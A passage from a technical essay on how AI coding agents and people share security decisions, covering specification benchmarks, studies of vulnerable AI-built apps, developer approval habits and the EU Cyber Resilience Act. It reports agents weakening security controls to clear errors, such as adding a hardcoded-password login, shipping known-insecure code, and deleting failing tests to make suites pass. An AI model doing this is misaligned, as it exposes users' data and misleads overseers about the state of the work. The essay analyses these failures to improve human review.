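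A developer could still prove that `get_invoice` is safe by assuming that files don't change between the check and the read. The proof would be valid, but whether the assumption is true depends on who can write to the folder. The assumption may be reasonable if only the billing system can, but not if other users can add files. A safer program has the operating system enforce the folder limit as it opens the file, which Linux supports through the `openat2` call.

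Every proof has assumptions like this, and it usually also assumes that the operating system and the proof checker work correctly. These assumptions belong in the threat model, where someone who knows the server can challenge them.

### How well models write formal specifications

The scores below range from 28% to 99%, mostly because researchers measure specification writing in different ways. Each score is for a leading model of its time.

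| Benchmark and criterion | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA, original tests | o3 | 52.3% |
| VERINA, original tests | GPT-5.5 | 68.8% |
| VERINA, harder tests | GPT-5.5 | 44.4% |
| COINS, proofs on concrete cases | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.0% |
| CLEVER, provably equivalent to the human version | Claude Opus 4.6, best of several attempts | 41.6% |
| CLEVER, a valid reading of the task | Claude Opus 4.6, best of several attempts | 98.8% |

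The o3 score comes from *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), a benchmark in which models write code, specifications and proofs. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made VERINA's tests harder by having a model write incorrect programs that satisfy flawed specifications. For example, a flawed specification for sorting might require only a list of the right length in ascending order. A program that returns five zeros for any five numbers would satisfy it. With such cases in the tests, GPT-5.5's specification score fell by 24 percentage points, while its code score fell by 11, from 96.8% to 86.2%.

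Bai and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is fundamentally harder for models than writing code. That may be true, but they chose the new wrong answers because other models' specifications had wrongly accepted them, so a larger drop for specifications was to be expected.

The COINS score probably underestimates the quality of model-written specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues had a model try to prove that each specification accepts a set of correct results, then checked that it couldn't prove the same for incorrect ones. Gemini's specifications passed on 46 of 164 tasks. But when Gemini tried to prove that the researchers' own specifications accept the correct results, it succeeded on only 50. As Yang and colleagues point out, a failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or that the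 prover wasn't good enough.

To score a point on CLEVER, a model had to prove that its specification was equivalent to one that a person had written. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit the benchmark and found that 80 of its 161 human specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The 98.8% is less certain because the agents themselves judged which of their specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected the leading agent's work.

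For small functions, then, the best models write good specifications much more often than the lower scores suggest. But these benchmarks all consist of short, self-contained programming problems, many about lists and numbers, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can specify who may download an invoice.

### Checking that a specification means what its author intended

The audit of CLEVER shows that experts can overlook errors in a specification a few lines long. Several methods researchers use to score models can also help a team check its own specifications.

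*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a tool that runs a specification on many generated inputs to check whether it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and whether it allows more than one output for the same input. The tool found 13 defects in VERINA's specifications in nine minutes, while a method based on equivalence proofs took about eight hours. The tool also found 18 defects in CLEVER, but Sosso and colleagues later reported 80, so a specification that passes this kind of check can still have defects.

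A team can also ask a model to write a bad program that satisfies the specification, as Bai and colleagues did. For the folder property, the model might write the function that refuses everyone, or one that returns the same invoice to every customer. The team could see from either one which property to add.

People who can't read logic can check concrete cases. Someone in billing could fill in the second column of this table, and a developer the third:

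| Case | What should happen | Does the folder property require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben requests his own invoice | He gets it | No, a refusal is also allowed |
| Ben requests `../../../etc/passwd` | The page refuses | Yes |
| Anna requests Ben's invoice | The page refuses | No, returning it is also allowed |
| Ben's accountant requests Ben's invoice | Not yet decided | No |
| An invoice becomes a link to the password file after the check | The page refuses | Only if the property applies at the moment of reading |

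Four of the five rows show a gap or an open question. A model can draft the test cases, but if it also writes the expected results, the tests may just repeat the model's assumptions.

### Will specification remain a human task?

One view is that specification will become the main work left to people, because models are taking over the coding and the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and 27% in Lean, where the proof writer has to supply more of the steps. In *AutoSpec* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of 159 tasks in Lean when given both the program and the specification.

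Writing the specifications takes more effort. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks of expert work to write 164 short ones. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests models that work from their own specifications, notes that an error in a specification can change the objective of the code that follows. The model may then correctly prove that its program meets the wrong specification.

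The opposing view is that models will soon write most specifications too. The best evidence for it is the CLEVER audit, in which AI agents found that about half of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong. AutoBaxBuilder's model also found attacks that security experts had missed. If people are this unreliable at writing specifications, it would be odd to reserve the job for them.

Both views seem partly right, because writing a specification involves both choosing a rule and expressing it precisely. Models may already express rules more precisely than most programmers do. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 small tasks, it produced 290 specifications, even though each task came with examples. A model can list the possible readings faster than a person can, and it can often guess which one the requester meant. But there is no correct reading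 to find until someone has decided, for example, whether accountants may download their clients' invoices.

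## Deciding what people must approve and who is responsible

A person has to decide the rule about accountants, but the choice to hash passwords doesn't need discussion. A team that wants useful approvals from people has to separate these two kinds of decision, because an engineer who has to approve 40 decisions will probably stop reading well before the last one.

### Conventions, facts and risks

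The security decisions behind a piece of code are roughly of three kinds:

| Kind of decision | Examples from the invoice page | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Hash passwords, keep file paths inside the folder | Common practice, which a model has seen many times |
| Deployment fact | Strangers can reach the page, some customers live in the EU | Someone who knows, or a record the agent can read |
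| Risk choice | Lock an account after five wrong passwords, even though this can lock out honest customers | Someone with the authority to accept the consequences |

The lockout rule shows why a risk choice has no technically correct answer. Suppose the page locks an account for an hour after five wrong passwords. An attacker gets about 120 guesses a day per account, which is too few to find a decent password. But anyone who knows the customers' email addresses can lock them out. Keeping 10,000 customers locked out takes 50,000 wrong logins an hour, or about 14 a second, which one ordinary computer can send.

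A lockout is only a nuisance if the invoices also go out by email, and the company might accept it, but it could be dangerous if the page held hospital records. Two competent engineers could disagree about the rule without either making a mistake.

The categories overlap a little. Hashing passwords is a convention, for example, but a slower hash protects them better and uses more server time, so somebody has to decide how slow the hash should be.

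### Whether better models remove the need for people

If models keep improving, people may no longer need to specify security at all. The steep rise in Endor Labs' scores during 2026 gives this idea some support.

The case is strongest for conventions. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of making five models write safer code. All four worked best against SQL injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, and could remove it in every case. Missing input validation and missing rate limits were much harder to fix. Jahromi and colleagues attribute this to complexity. A simpler explanation may be that SQL injection has a standard repair that works almost everywhere, whereas a rate limit has to be set according to how often real customers use the service.

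Even for conventions, a stronger model isn't always the best remedy. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities across 182 of the applications. In 55.5% of cases, the cause was a rule the user's request hadn't stated, such as hashing passwords or checking permissions on the server.

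For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to the point just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each setup three times and counted how often the flaw came back:

| Setup | All 70 flaws | The 22 flaws from unstated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna), short request | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Middle model (GPT-5.6 Terra), short request | 25.7% | 24.2% |
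| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol), short request | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Middle model, told the code must be ready for production | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Middle model, with general security instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Middle model, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% | 36.4% |

The strongest model did no better than the middle one, but mentioning production reduced the flaws from unstated rules by three quarters, so the middle model evidently knew most of these rules already. The phrase may have worked because it supplied a deployment fact, that real people would use the application. An agent has less reason to add the protections if it takes the project for a demonstration. Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and all three models come from one family.

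Deng and colleagues found that when the request was detailed, the agent followed the technical instructions more literally, which left less room for its own judgement about security. A long specification that omits security may therefore be worse than a short one.

For deployment facts, what the agent can see matters more than how capable it is. An agent that can read the hosting settings can find out that the page is public, but if nobody has written down that the sales team plans to open the page to outside partners next month, even the most capable agent would have to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

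Better models help least with risk choices, though they may still help a lot. A model might predict the effects of a lockout rule more accurately than anyone at the company, so it makes sense to ask for its recommendation. But a wrong rule would hurt the company's customers, who can hold the head of billing to account in a way that they can't hold a model. The head of billing can also approve a limit, such as keeping lockout complaints below 20 a day, and let the agent pick any rule that stays within it.

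Agents already make risk choices that nobody delegated to them. Deng and colleagues traced 8.4% of the vulnerabilities to agents that had weakened a security control to clear an error. One agent responded to a login error by adding a second login route with a hardcoded password. Another 14.7% came from shortcuts that suited a demonstration. In each case the agent accepted a risk for everyone whose data the application might hold. In the repeated tasks, the stronger model took such shortcuts in 29.0% of runs, compared with 37.7% for the middle model.

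### How people state and review security requirements

A person's approval is useful only if the person notices what is wrong. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford ran an early test of this in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students, of whom 33 had access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 did not. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five.

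In one task, much like the invoice page, participants had to write a function that opens files only inside `/safedir`. Four of the 33 people with the assistant solved it securely, compared with four of the 14 without. One participant included the restriction in the prompt, and the assistant wrote code that checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The participant accepted the code even though it didn't meet the stated requirement, since `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes that check but leads outside the directory.

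The study is now mainly of historical interest because Codex is long out of date. The groups were also small, and the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056) once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds.

Newer experiments haven't found the same harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers from a freelancing site to build a small web application with user accounts. Some used the free version of Gemini, some the paid version, and some no AI. Security didn't differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

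It is hard to tell from such studies whether AI-written code is less secure than human code. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, point out that the comparisons contradict each other and are rarely like for like. In one, a single programmer wrote all the human code. In another, the models worked from descriptions that the researchers had extracted from finished human code, so the models arguably had a different task from the humans.

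There is more agreement that people rarely mention security to the model. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Copilot raised the number of working solutions to the harder Gmail task from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22. No solution that the researchers analysed was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

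The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One asked for a security review of finished code, received several recommendations, and left the task without applying them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first version accepted any server's certificate, and Copilot advised replacing that part before production. It fixed the problem only after the developer asked it to double-check the code.

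When Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings but never mentioned three protections missing from the Gmail code. Many of the developers could therefore have made their code more secure, though not fully secure, by adding one sentence asking for a review. But they described only three of the 44 solutions written with Copilot as insecure, compared with eight of the 44 written without it.

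For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 professional developers about security and watched them work with Gemini right afterwards. The paper's main account says that nobody mentioned security in their first prompt, although another passage implies that two people did. Only two developers found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained.

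Most of these developers trusted the AI's code only moderately, rating their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. In interviews two years earlier for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), most participants also mistrusted AI suggestions. People can distrust a tool in general and still accept a particular piece of its code, especially in a study where nothing is at stake. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result in his real job.

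With agents, people also have to approve actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. These actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully aren't much more careful about approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

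The 61% figure may sound worse than it is, since it counts developers who let the agent open web pages freely but read every command that could delete data. Still, 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that reviewing code and approving actions are separate habits.

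People who can't program have even less basis for judging the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the quality of AI-generated code. But about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

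All this is a reason to ask people for fewer approvals and to make each one easier to judge. Tests and safe defaults can enforce most conventions, and permission settings can block dangerous commands. People then need to supply only the missing facts and decide which risks to accept. The wording of each request also matters. The head of billing can't judge "Allow changes to `routes.py`?", but she can answer "After this change, anyone with the link can open any invoice. Is that right?"

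### Who answers for generated code

OWASP gives the simplest rule: the developer who accepts and commits the code is responsible for it. Every AI-generated change should have a human owner, whose approval means they have reviewed and understood it. A review by another AI doesn't count as approval. OWASP also recommends recording who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it.

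NIST's 2024 supplement to its framework, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because it assumes that developers will evaluate all code before use. In *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, warn that such tools can't replace experienced developers. The agencies recommend that companies analyze the risks before introducing the tools and add enough quality assurance staff to handle the extra code.

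The agencies' point about staff matters because OWASP's rule is hard to follow without those staff. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Making a developer responsible for more code than anyone could read lets a company assign blame, but it doesn't make the code safer. The developer also shouldn't have to be responsible for every decision. For example, the head of billing should answer for whether locking out customers is acceptable, while the developer can answer for whether the lockout works.

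#### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a written risk assessment for software and connected devices that businesses supply on the EU market. Most of the Act's duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name. A company that sells software written by an AI agent is therefore still its manufacturer.

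Article 13 requires the manufacturer to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and to take the results into account from planning through to maintenance. The assessment has to consider at least:

- the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use
- the conditions of use, such as the operating environment and the assets to protect
- how long people are likely to use the product.

The manufacturer must also state which of the Act's security requirements apply, explain how the product meets them, and justify leaving any out. The requirements include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and resilience against denial-of-service attacks. The manufacturer must include the assessment in the product's technical documentation and update it as appropriate while supporting the product. A good threat model already contains much of this material.

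The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The risk assessment and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

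The invoice page may well fall outside the Act, because the company runs it as a website rather than selling it as a product. If the invoices contain personal data, the EU's data protection law still requires security appropriate to the risk. If the company later sells the download program to other firms, it will have the manufacturer's duties under the Act. Nobody can tell from the code whether the company plans to do so.

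### When the requester has no security knowledge

A shop owner who builds an invoice page by chatting with an agent probably won't write a threat model or know what to look for in the code, so the platform's defaults in effect serve as the threat model. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that the agent's choices about logins, input and libraries then determine the application's security, often without anyone reading the relevant lines.

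Database permissions are a good example of a choice the shop owner may never know about. A new database may refuse every request until someone writes an access rule, in case a visitor is an attacker. Or it may answer every request until someone writes a rule, which is safe only if everyone on the internet can be trusted.

Lovable is a platform that builds applications from a conversation. A public vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, describes Lovable-generated sites whose database rules were too weak to keep strangers from reading users' data. According to the record, Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

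That is a poor way to protect anyone's data, even if it may be a sound reading of a contract. Deng and colleagues call the general problem "responsibility misalignment". The agent does most of the design, but the user remains responsible for the result and may be unable to judge it. In one of their cases, an application saved copies of its database as ordinary files and relied on the user to keep them out of the public code repository. The user published the files, which included customers' email addresses and hashed passwords. Leaving security steps to the user in this way caused 6.1% of the vulnerabilities in the study.

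The platform is often better placed to act. It usually hosts the application, so it can tell whether strangers can reach it, and it can check for exposed passwords and missing access rules before publication. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a scan in Lovable that uses a language model to find security problems and can fix them automatically. Deng and colleagues want tools to go further and block the work until someone resolves a known risk. In about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had identified the danger and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment that would be little help to someone who can't read code.

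No default can supply the shop's own rules, but the platform can ask for them without using security terms:

- Who should be able to open this page: anyone, people with an account, or only you?
- Should customers see only their own invoices?
- Does anyone else, such as an accountant, need to see them?

The shop owner can answer all three questions. She doesn't know how to turn the answers into code, but models do that well. If she skips a question, the platform should choose the most restrictive answer, because customers will complain about a refusal but may never learn of a leak.

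Stricter defaults will annoy some users, and a platform that competes on speed has a reason to keep them loose. Until the defaults improve, Deng and colleagues advise people without security expertise to treat generated applications as prototypes and not to expose them casually to real users. These people can also tell the agent, with almost no effort, that the application must be ready for production.

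### A one-page approval record

A team can put the important decisions on a single page and store it with the code. For the invoice page, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who decided or wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Customers can download their own invoices | Owner: lead developer |
| Agent and model | Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | Lead developer |
| Threat model | Version 3. Anyone on the internet may send any file name. | Agent drafted it, lead developer and billing corrected it |
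| Requirements from the catalogue | FILE-03: stay inside the folder. ACCESS-01: check permission. | Security engineer, who also approved level L2 |
| Requirement from the business | Each invoice is confidential to one customer | Head of billing |
| Decisions left to the model | Choice of password-hashing library. Wording of error messages. Sessions end after 30 minutes. | Agent listed them, lead developer read the list |
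| Tests | Anna can't get Ben's invoice, and Ben can. Three path traversal attacks fail. | Second developer, before seeing the code |
| Accepted risk | An attacker can lock customers out for an hour at a time. Invoices also go out by email. | Head of billing, until the emails stop |
| Open question | May accountants download their clients' invoices? The page refuses them for now. | Head of billing, by 15 January |

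Each person approves only what they can judge. The head of billing judges how much inconvenience customers will tolerate, and the developers judge technical risks such as path traversal.

The row for decisions left to the model deserves the closest reading because it can contain a risk choice that looks like a technical detail, such as the 30-minute session. A shorter session protects customers who use shared computers, but a longer one saves everyone else from logging in again. If the lead developer thinks customers would care about the session length, she should move that decision to the head of billing's part of the record.

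The tests need a separate author because, as OWASP warns, agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting failing tests or writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour. OWASP advises people to write the tests for logins, permissions, input validation and encryption themselves. It also recommends an automatic check that flags any change in which an agent removes a test.

The team should reopen the record when an entry stops being true. If the company stops emailing invoices, a lockout will keep customers from getting them at all, and the head of billing will have to decide again.
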